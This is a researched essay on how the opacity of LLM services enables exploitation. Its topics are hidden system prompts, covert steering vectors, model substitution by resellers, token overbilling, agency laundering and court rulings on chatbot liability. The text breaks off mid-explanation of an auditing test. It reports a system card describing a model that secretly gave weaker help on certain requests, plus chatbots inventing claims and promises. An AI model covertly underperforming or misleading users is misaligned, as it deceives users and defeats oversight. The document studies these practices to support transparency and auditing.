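# How the opacity of large language models can be exploited, and what transparency can do about it

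## What is hidden in a large language model, and from whom

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do many search engines, writing tools and customer-service chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Few of them run a model on their own machine. Most use an app or a web page that sends their text to computers someone else controls and returns an answer. Whoever runs the model for other people is its operator. That can be the company that developed it, a hosting company that rents out the computers, or a business whose product uses it, and one message may pass through all three.

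People who use a service built on a large language model usually cannot find out which model answered, what instructions accompanied their question, what texts the developer trained the model on, or why it gave that answer. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity. Some of it exists because an operator keeps information secret, and some because nobody, including the developer, understands the model's computation well enough to explain the answer.

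### What a model is

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model itself is a mathematical function. Its input is the sequence of tokens so far, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | tokens so far; weights)

The weights are numbers that set how strongly each of the model's small processing units, or neurons, acts on those in the next layer. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions, or even more than a trillion. Given "The capital of France is", for example, a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and spread the other 0.05 over the rest of its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a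 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights. They start as random numbers. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer works to improve the model's answers. People supply examples of good answers or mark which ones they prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. A bank's programmer can point to the line of code that refuses withdrawals above a limit, but the weights are a very long list of numbers with no such lines.

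Users see almost nothing of this stage. Developers often do not publish the size, make-up or origin of the training data, as Liao and Vaughan point out, so a user cannot check whether the developer favoured some sources or left others out. Outsiders, who are neither operator nor user, can also affect the result, since a page they put on the web may end up in the training data. The weights behind a service also change. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes services in which newer models frequently replace older ones, possibly with little notice.

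### One message, there and back

Suppose a pharmacy chain's app has a chat assistant that runs on a model the chain rents from a developer. A customer with a sore back asks the assistant which painkiller to take.

The message first reaches the pharmacy's server, which puts a system prompt in front of it, containing instructions from the operator that the customer normally does not see. The operator may instruct the model to keep answers short, to recommend a doctor when in doubt, or to name the chain's own brand first. The server can also add other material, such as earlier messages or web pages from a search, and the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. If a drug maker wrote one of those pages for chatbots to read, the model receives the drug maker's text along with the pharmacy's.

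The bundle then goes to the developer, whose software chooses which model to run. A single product name can cover several models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that picked a fast model or a slower reasoning model for each request, based on the complexity of the conversation and the need for tools, among other things. When users reached their usage limits, "mini" versions took over. The following month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of further routing, message by message, for sensitive and emotional topics. In his statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, he added that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The routing rules have since changed. According to a 2026 OpenAI help page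 for Plus and Pro subscribers, the Instant setting does not switch to a higher thinking level for complex requests, but ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI disclosed all of this, but an operator could use the same kind of routing to substitute a cheaper model without telling users.

The chosen model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers transform until the last one produces the probabilities for the next token. The numbers in between are the model's internal activity, and whoever controls the servers can change them while the model runs. One method is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activity in a direction known to strengthen or weaken some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. This changes the answers without changing the question, the system prompt or the stored weights.

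Many current models also generate a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out as text, before they answer. The operator decides whether to show the customer all of it, a summary or nothing, and may charge for it in any case. A filter may then block the answer, and the pharmacy's server can edit whatever it receives before the customer reads it.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described some of these techniques unusually plainly, and it regarded them as ready for a commercial service. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for the company's model Claude Fable 5. According to the card, the model would give less effective help with requests about building frontier language models, through methods such as modified prompts, steering vectors or small adjustments to the weights, and users would not see these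 safeguards at work. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and walked back the policy after an outcry among researchers.

The pharmacy's customer sees only a paragraph about painkillers. The customer learns little by asking again, because the words are chosen partly at random and the same model can produce a different answer. If Tuesday's answer differs from Monday's, the cause may be a new model, a rewritten system prompt or chance.

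### Opaque to whom

The pharmacy's staff know what their system prompt says, so calling the assistant a black box is incomplete without saying for whom. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. For working out who can exploit whom, it is more useful to ask whether a particular person is able to find out a particular fact. By this standard, the system prompt is opaque to a customer because she cannot find out what it says, but the developer's published documentation is not, even if she has never opened it, because she could read it.

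For the painkiller question the facts might be distributed like this:

| Fact | Customer | Pharmacy chain | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system prompt says | Hidden | Known | Can look it up |
| Which model answered | Hidden, unless an operator tells | Has the developer's word | Known |
| Whether a steering vector was active | Hidden | Hidden | Known |
| Which texts went into training | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | On file, but far too much to read |
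| Why the answer has "ibuprofen" and not "paracetamol" | Hidden | Hidden | Largely hidden |

The pharmacy is an operator to its customer and a customer of the developer, so it can keep things from its customer while the developer keeps things from it. This arrangement is common. Liao and Vaughan note that the party adapting a model is often not the party that built it, and may have access to it only through an API, a programming interface that passes text in and out.

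### What a decision can reveal and what it cannot

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or a state may deliberately keep information secret. People may lack the technical training to understand the algorithm. And in machine learning, the computation may fit badly with the way people reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that she drew these distinctions for a practical purpose, because one has to recognise the kind of opacity before one can match it to a remedy.

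Secrecy and complexity can each make a system opaque without the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It is a black box because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. If the owner published it, a patient reader could presumably work through how it calculates a score. Some developers of large language models let anyone download the weights, but people who have them still cannot read off why the model prefers, say, ibuprofen to another painkiller.

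Large language models are opaque partly because of their size. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce it. A person who checked one per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years for a single token. Creel argues that even a complete check would leave it unclear how much each neuron contributed and why the network succeeded, although at least in a smaller network one can use the input and the weights to trace every neuron's response and predict the result. Burrell described the problem as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A pharmacist who recommends a painkiller can give two or three reasons, such as the customer's stomach or her other tablets. The model's computation consists of billions of small contributions, and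 none of them need correspond to a reason of this kind.

Lack of expertise has different remedies, such as teaching or a trusted specialist who reads on the layman's behalf. If the developer published its training code, the pharmacy's customer would understand no more than before, though a rival's engineers would learn a good deal.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and distinguishes three things that even skilled people may not know about a system: which algorithm it carries out, how its code does so, and what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. One can know the first without the second, and both without the third. Creel devised this scheme for scientific computing, but knowledge of the single run, which she calls run transparency, is the part that matters most for chat services. The system prompt, the choice of model and the steering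 vector are all facts about a run, so even a completely honest document about a model in general does not disclose them.

According to Doboszewski and Elder, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a neural network learns from opacity about what it has learned. A developer can choose the training procedure, run it from start to finish, and still be unable to list what the weights have absorbed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, in which feedback and small initial differences limit what researchers can understand. An outsider who slips material into the training data can exploit this opacity, because they may know something about the finished model that its developer does not.

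A company could publish its system prompt, name the model that answered and state whether any steering was active, and a law could require it to. It cannot disclose why the model produced one word and not another, because nobody has that information in a form that a person could use. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) therefore treats the opacity of large models as intrinsic to their mathematics and not merely a product of secrecy or inadequate documentation. "Intrinsic" is slightly too strong if it implies that nothing can be learned, since research into models' internals is making partial progress, but a regulator cannot set a deadline for such discoveries.

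Secrecy also makes a model's complexity harder to study, and companies can use that complexity as an excuse for what they keep secret. La Malfa and colleagues observe that explanation techniques that need access to a model's internals do not work on models that people can reach only as a service. Secrecy therefore keeps independent researchers from the harder problem of explaining how the model works. If someone complained that the pharmacy's assistant keeps naming the house brand, the pharmacy could reply that nobody really knows why language models answer as they do. That is more or less true of the choice of a single word, but here it would be an evasion, because a line in the system prompt accounts for the pattern. Secrecy does not prove bad faith, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but a company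 can still be asked to defend its choice to do so.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

The terms for the remedies are often confused. Liao and Vaughan acknowledge that transparency has no agreed definition, but use it to mean the information an operator should disclose so that the people concerned can understand a model well enough for their purposes. Publishing the system prompt is one example. Interpretability is research that tries to find out what computation inside a model produces its behaviour. Publishing the weights lets more people do this research but does not itself explain the model's behaviour.

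In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) defines an explanation as the details or reasons that should make a system's functioning clear or easy to understand for a particular audience. He distinguishes between whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the output, and whether it is plausible, meaning its audience finds it convincing. A language model can generate explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

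The pharmacy's customer can get an explanation by asking the assistant why it suggested ibuprofen, and the answer will be immediate and fluent. But La Malfa and colleagues point out that the service handles that question like any other query, by generating more text, so the reasons it gives may or may not match what went on in the model. If the system prompt includes an instruction to favour the house brand and not to mention doing so, the answer will probably cite inflammation and leave out the instruction.

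## When not knowing becomes a weakness others can use

The pharmacy's customer loses nothing merely because she cannot read the system prompt. She loses something if the chain uses the prompt to sell her a dearer tablet than she needs, and her not being able to read it is what makes that easy. Written out, the argument that opacity leads to exploitation has four premises:

1. Someone other than the user can change what the model does.
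2. Some of these changes benefit that person at the user's expense.
3. The user cannot detect the change from the answers.
4. Some people will take such an advantage if they expect to get away with it.

If all four are true, operators or outsiders will sometimes exploit users.

Operators and outsiders can change what a model does, for example through the system prompt or the training data, but not all of these changes hurt the user. A company's instruction to recommend a doctor when in doubt serves both the customer and the company, while an instruction to name the company's own brand first may serve only the company.

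The argument depends mostly on its premise about detection. An assistant without the instruction would also name the house brand sometimes, so a single answer proves nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant would name it in 30% of answers without the instruction and names it in 40% with it. A researcher who asked about 170 times would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. But she would need to know the 30% rate already, and she cannot measure it because she cannot run the chain's assistant without the instruction. She might still learn of the instruction another way, such as through an employee leaking the prompt, so detection is unlikely but not impossible.

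Human advisers and firms are opaque too. A customer cannot see into a pharmacist's head or know whether head office pays a bonus for selling the house brand. Language models change the problem. A pharmacy chain that wants its staff to push the brand has to instruct several hundred pharmacists, who have professional duties of their own, and any one of them may object or call a journalist. If the chain uses an AI assistant, one employee can add a line to the system prompt, and it takes effect in every conversation at once, or only in those the chain selects. In other respects, the assistant is easier to check than the staff. Someone can ask it the same question 170 times and get a fresh answer each time, which nobody can do with a pharmacist, and a court can order the company to hand over its prompts and logs. The comparison with pharmacists is mainly useful as a benchmark. They are licensed,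 inspected and liable for bad advice because their customers cannot judge the advice, and it would be odd to ask less of software that gives the same advice.

### When cheating pays

The simplest economic model of wrongdoing turns the premise about getting away with it into arithmetic. Cheating pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty includes fines, compensation and lost customers. Detection requires someone to notice the practice and prove it well enough for a regulator, a court or the public to act.

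Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the house-brand instruction earns the chain €200,000 a year and exposure would cost it €1 million. If the chain works through its pharmacists, it puts the chance of exposure at 50%, so the expected penalty is €500,000 and the scheme is not worth it. If it uses the chat assistant, perhaps one such scheme in five comes to light, and a quarter of those leave enough evidence to act on, so the chance of a penalty is 5%. The expected penalty drops to €50,000, and the chain comes out €150,000 ahead on average, although the gain and the penalty itself have not changed. The scheme is profitable on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%.

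A regulator who cannot raise the chance of detection can raise the penalty instead. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed €4 million, and with a 1% chance, €20 million. But a small hosting company with €500,000 in the bank cannot pay €4 million, so threatening it with more makes no difference. Very large penalties would also hit honest operators whose models went wrong by accident, because opacity makes it hard to tell whether a fault was deliberate. Confiscating the profits adds little deterrence. The chain would still keep its €200,000 in the 95% of cases where nobody exposes it, which is worth €190,000 on average, against an expected penalty of €50,000.

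### A service that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists call what is on sale here a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such goods in 1973. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast them with goods whose quality is easier to judge. People know what petrol is like before they buy it, inspect clothes in the shop, and find out about a wine by drinking it.

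A mechanic decides what repair a car needs and then sells it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as those where the expert knows more about the quality the consumer needs than the consumer does. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid. She may at least be able to look at the part the mechanic took out and see whether it was broken. A language model's user has only an answer and perhaps a line on an invoice. She never sees the answer that a better model, or the same model without its instructions, would have given her.

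The literature distinguishes three ways of cheating in such markets, and each has a counterpart in language models:

| | At the garage | With a language model | Pricing that rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A repair too slight to cure the fault | A smaller model or less reasoning than the question needs | Flat monthly fee |
| Overtreatment | Replacing a part that worked | Lengthy reasoning about a simple question | Fee per token |
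| Overcharging | Billing for a part the mechanic never fitted | Billing for tokens or a model the user did not get | Fee per token |

An operator that charges a flat fee is tempted to do too little, because every token costs it money and brings in nothing. If it charges per token, it earns more by producing extra text. An operator that quietly answers with a cheaper model than the one it bills for both undertreats and overcharges.

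The comparison with car repair has limits. Some answers are easy to check after use, such as whether a program runs or a restaurant is at the address given. Medical, legal and financial advice is much closer to car repair, and so is a recommendation among products that all work. A mechanic also usually knows what the car needs, whereas an operator's software has to estimate how much computation a question needs. Some undertreatment will therefore be an honest mistake, and a dishonest operator can claim that deliberate undertreatment was one too.

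Operators that cheat sometimes lose customers, and the penalty in the formula already includes that loss. But customers can leave in protest only over something they have found out about. Anthropic faced an outcry over the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 because its own system card described them. Competition can even make things worse when buyers can compare prices but not quality, because an operator that cuts quality can then undercut one that doesn't.

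Research on credence goods gives this defence only modest support. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models repeated dealings between consumers and experts and finds that overtreatment and undertreatment can persist side by side. A cheap, inadequate treatment can even serve as a "hook" that gets the consumer to accept the expert's recommendation. Better diagnostic skill among providers can increase undertreatment, while giving them access to a consumer's diagnosis history can reduce it. These results are theoretical and concern services in general. On language models in particular, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that the number of small providers, which have less reputation to lose, is growing, and that even highly regulated industries have exploited what their customers could not check, as when carmakers falsified emissions data.

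People do not cheat whenever it is profitable, though. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) summarizes 20 years of field research that found widespread overcharging and undertreatment in human markets, but also laboratory experiments in which participants still reached moderate levels of cooperation because they cared to some extent about how others fared. The formula measures how tempting it is to cheat, and the argument holds even if only some operators give in.

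### Escaping the blame

Opacity can also help those responsible avoid accountability after something has gone wrong. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering. A party launders its agency when it is morally responsible for some matter, gives another person or process a causal role in it, and presents that person or process as neutral, reliable or the like. By doing so, the party obscures how far it caused the outcome and fails to account properly for what happened.

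Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she hands the decision to a committee she knows will abolish it, then tells those who complain that the committee decided. If she had appointed the same committee because she sincerely believed in democratic governance, it would not have been laundering, even with the same foreseeable result. Her wrong is the pretense, which stops people from asking for her real reasons.

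An algorithm can take the committee's place. Rubel and colleagues compare two ways the ride-hailing company Uber got its drivers to work longer. Its app reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal, and announced when high demand would probably raise fares. The reminders were a nudge, perhaps an objectionable one, but Uber openly described them as an incentive. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said that the market set the fares, although Uber had designed the pricing system and used it to bring drivers onto the road. Only the second practice counts as laundering. The pharmacy chain would be doing the same if it wrote the house-brand instruction and then told a reporter that the AI simply recommends whatever suits the patient.

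The best-known case of a company trying to avoid responsibility for its chatbot is a small claim from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline rejected the application. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

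In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. Those words are his reading of the airline's argument, though many retellings attribute them to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that it had not taken reasonable care. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

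This fits the definition of agency laundering only in part. Air Canada owed its passenger a duty of care, put the chatbot between itself and him, and offered it as a source of information about fares. But the airline's argument applied to human staff as much as to software, so it did not depend on the chatbot being opaque, and nothing in the decision suggests that the airline wanted the chatbot to mislead anyone. It looks more like a clumsy attempt to avoid a bill than like the chair's scheme. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, but Rivers did not need to know, because he could compare the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to.

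Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person absorbs blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She applies the idea to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Control-room staff shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early press reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and managers had for weeks put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Elish accepts that the staff made mistakes, but argues that the attention they drew hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

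No Air Canada employee took the blame for the chatbot's mistake, but the airline tried to shift it to the customer, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In a chat service, the nearest human is usually the user, so the user is likely to become the moral crumple zone. A pharmacist who had to approve the assistant's recommendations without seeing its system prompt could also become one.

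### What courts made of the excuse in 2025 and 2026

Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users could check the links in its AI-written overviews and knew they should. The case concerned a search for a German publishing house together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious practices. None of the linked pages connected the publisher or a related company with the dubious businesses named in the overview, so the judges treated the text as Google's own statement. They answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if listeners could have disproved it, and that an overview would be of little use if people had to check every link. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the regional court granted both companies an interim injunction, with fines of up to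 €250,000 for each breach.

LG München I also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would often have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claim. Google has said that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the linked pages did not contain the claim. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reported in June that Google had announced an appeal, so the ruling may not last.

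*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists German decisions that reached similar results under different statutes, from Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025 and from the higher regional court in Hamm in May 2026. In the Hamm case, a chatbot used by Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, credited the company's two managing directors with specialist medical titles they did not have. The rest of the website never made this claim, according to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct (Härting, *A chatbot gone astray*) and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may yet decide the point.

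A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim, and its output included a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the judges held that the promise did not bind the provider, that Liang could not reasonably rely on it, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. They found no fault, because the provider had used the industry's standard measures for accuracy and had displayed prominent warnings. They also did not shift the blame to the chatbot, which in their view could not make a legally binding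 promise.

In the United States the question is still open. In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but this lets the case proceed without deciding whether Google is liable. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

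Each of these disputes began with evidence the claimant could show. Moffatt had a screenshot and a refused refund, and the publishers could search for their own names. But if a hidden instruction steers a customer to a more expensive painkiller, the customer gets a genuine product that works and has no false statement to show a judge. Liability raises the penalty for wrongdoing that is discovered but does little to make discovery more likely.

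### When the operator did not know either

The company whose name is on a service can also be a victim of someone exploiting the model's opacity. The pharmacy chain can be harmed by a steering vector it cannot see, and the developer by text that an outsider slipped into the training data.

Rubel and colleagues accept that ignorance can limit responsibility, but they consider both what a company knew and what it could have found out under reasonable conditions. By that standard, the pharmacy chain has no excuse for not knowing its own system prompt, but it has a good excuse for not knowing about the developer's steering vector. Aesthetify could have asked its chatbot about the company's two directors. The Munich judges similarly noted that Google could compare an overview with the pages it drew on, even without contacting the pages' owners, and had not done so after the publishers complained.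 The Hangzhou judges thought current technology did not allow a provider to check every answer to every possible question. Much of the disagreement between the German and Chinese rulings is about how much checking is feasible.

The standard matters because operators can profit from their chatbots' errors. A clinic led by specialists is more attractive to patients, so Aesthetify had little commercial reason to look for the titles its chatbot had invented, though nothing suggests it told the chatbot to invent them. If operators were responsible only for errors they knew about, they would have an incentive not to test. California's statute could leave a similar incentive in place, because a defendant may still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that has hardly tested its model can truthfully say it did not foresee what the model would do, and a court will then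 have to decide how much testing the developer should have done.

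## Selling a cheaper model or billing for work not done

An operator normally knows which model it runs and how many tokens it bills for, even though it may not know what its chatbot will say next. Its customers have to take its word for both the model and the token count. Researchers call it model substitution when an operator names and charges for one model but answers with another, usually a cheaper one.

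The replacement can be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, or a retrained variant. It can also be a quantised version of the right model, in which the operator has rounded the weights so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. The customer doesn't get what she paid for even when the operator's motive is harmless. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of an overloaded operator that diverts requests to a variant with spare capacity.

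As with the house-brand instruction, a single answer is weak evidence, because either model could have written it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expensive model answers 90% of a customer's questions correctly and the cheap one 80%. The cheap model is then twice as likely to give a wrong answer. If the customer initially put the chance of substitution at 5%, one wrong answer should raise it to about 10%, and a right answer should lower it slightly. Asking the model what it is helps little. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could often name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or quantisation. When a system prompt identified a model as Meta's LLaMA, the model usually gave that as its identity.

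### What an audit of resellers found

The clearest measurements come from an unofficial market. OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for students anywhere. Resellers serve people in both situations, and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network selling access illegally in China. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call such services shadow APIs. They searched the code published with papers from two large 2024 conferences for resellers' web addresses, looked for other projects using the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They found 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17.

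The team then audited three of these services between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. From each it bought access to eight models, which makes 24 endpoints, an endpoint being an address where a service offers one model. To identify what was answering, it used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, the closest match was not the model on sale:

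| Sold as | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
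| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a different release |

False alarms alone do not explain this many failures. When the researchers set up their own endpoints, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But only the six mismatches in the first four rows look like cost-cutting. A seller saves no money by delivering GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini, so some of the other mismatches may be careless routing or mistakes by the tool.

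Even the most striking result, that Reseller A charged the full official price for GPT-5 but served GLM-4-9B, needs some caution. On a mathematics competition, the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can match the original on standard tests. That is hard to believe here, because Qwen2.5-7B, an open model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% when they ran it on the same competition. A second statistical test confirmed that both endpoints' answers differed from official ones. Something was wrong with the endpoints, but the tool can only identify models in its library, and GLM-4-9B may just have been the closest model in it.

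All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers guess that someone had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The resellers may not have done this themselves. Their results were so similar that they could have shared a supplier, which may have deceived them as well as their customers. The audit does not establish anyone's intent or cover the other 14 services.

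### What is only possible, or only alleged, for the large companies

None of this is evidence against OpenAI or Google, whose own services were the audit's baseline. A developer that already routes requests between models could substitute a cheaper one more easily than any reseller could, but that ability isn't evidence that it does so.

One accusation does concern well-known developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included a chapter on "illicit distillation", which means training one model on another's answers without permission. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, had diverted customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the replies as their own. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reports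 in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts for more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, and that DeepSeek allegedly made more than 12.1 million in 14 days. If this is true, Kimi's customers did not get the model they had chosen, and their messages went to a company they had never dealt with. But Anthropic competes with both companies, and its claim rests on its own account records, not on an audit that outsiders could repeat.

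### Paying by the token

A provider can also inflate the bill without changing the model or its answer. Developers and hosting companies commonly charge businesses a fixed price per token, and the provider counts the tokens.

Customers who use reasoning models may be unable to see most of the tokens they are billed for. *CoIn* (2025) found that hidden reasoning often uses at least ten times as many tokens as the answer. One request shown in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) used 2,624 reasoning tokens. Those tokens would cost 2.6 cents at $10 per million, the official price of GPT-5's output at the time of the reseller audit. A business that sent a million such requests would pay about $26,000 for text it never sees. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as adding hidden tokens that raise the bill without necessarily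 improving the answer. Publishing the hidden text would not entirely prevent this, because a provider can also make a model reason for longer than the question needs. Auditors have proposed ways to check the token count, but *Token Inflation* (2026) points out that these checks often rely on evidence from the provider being checked.

A provider can misreport the token count even when the customer can read every word. Tokens vary in length, so the same text can be split into them in several ways. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a model answers a question with "Damascus", which it generates as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens instead, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

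The incentive follows from a simple equation:

profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost per token × tokens generated

Reporting more tokens increases the first term without changing the second. The customer cares about the text, which is the same, so she has no reason to complain. Competition adds to the temptation here too. A dishonest provider can advertise a price per token 20% below its rival's, report 25% more tokens, and earn the same amount per answer while the lower advertised price attracts the rival's customers.

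Disclosure makes overcharging harder but does not prevent it. If a provider must publish the probabilities the model gave each token, customers can challenge a sequence the model would never have produced. The paper proves that finding the longest sequence that would still pass this check is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In experiments with a small Llama model set to give unusually varied answers, a provider could still overcharge by 11.2% under the loosest rule about which tokens the model may pick, and by 0.28% under the strictest. These simulations on open models do not show that any company has done this.

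The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If two token sequences spell the same text but cost different amounts, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive one, so both must have the same price to remove that incentive. Any text can also be spelled out one character at a time, so the price of "ascus" as a single token must equal the combined price of its five characters, and the same goes for every other token. Among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that add up a price for each character remove the incentive. "Damascus" is then billed as eight characters however the provider splits it, and the customer can count them.

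A provider can convert its prices by multiplying the price per token by its average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, for example, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The provider's average margin stays the same, but it earns less on text that breaks into many short tokens, as languages other than English often do. In the experiments, between 6% and 8% of the small Llama model's answers would have lost money. Charging by character also does not stop a model from giving needlessly long answers, and it offers little protection against padded reasoning, since the customer cannot count the characters in reasoning that is hidden from her.

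### Catching a substitute by its surprising answers

A seller that replaces every tenth answer takes less risk than one that replaces them all, because most of its answers are genuine and an auditor has to detect a minority that she cannot recognise individually. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a statistical test published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. It scores a batch of answers in three steps.

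First, the auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising it finds each answer. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.95 has a surprise of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Since some questions invite more varied answers than others, the auditor compares the actual surprise with what the model would expect of its own writing:

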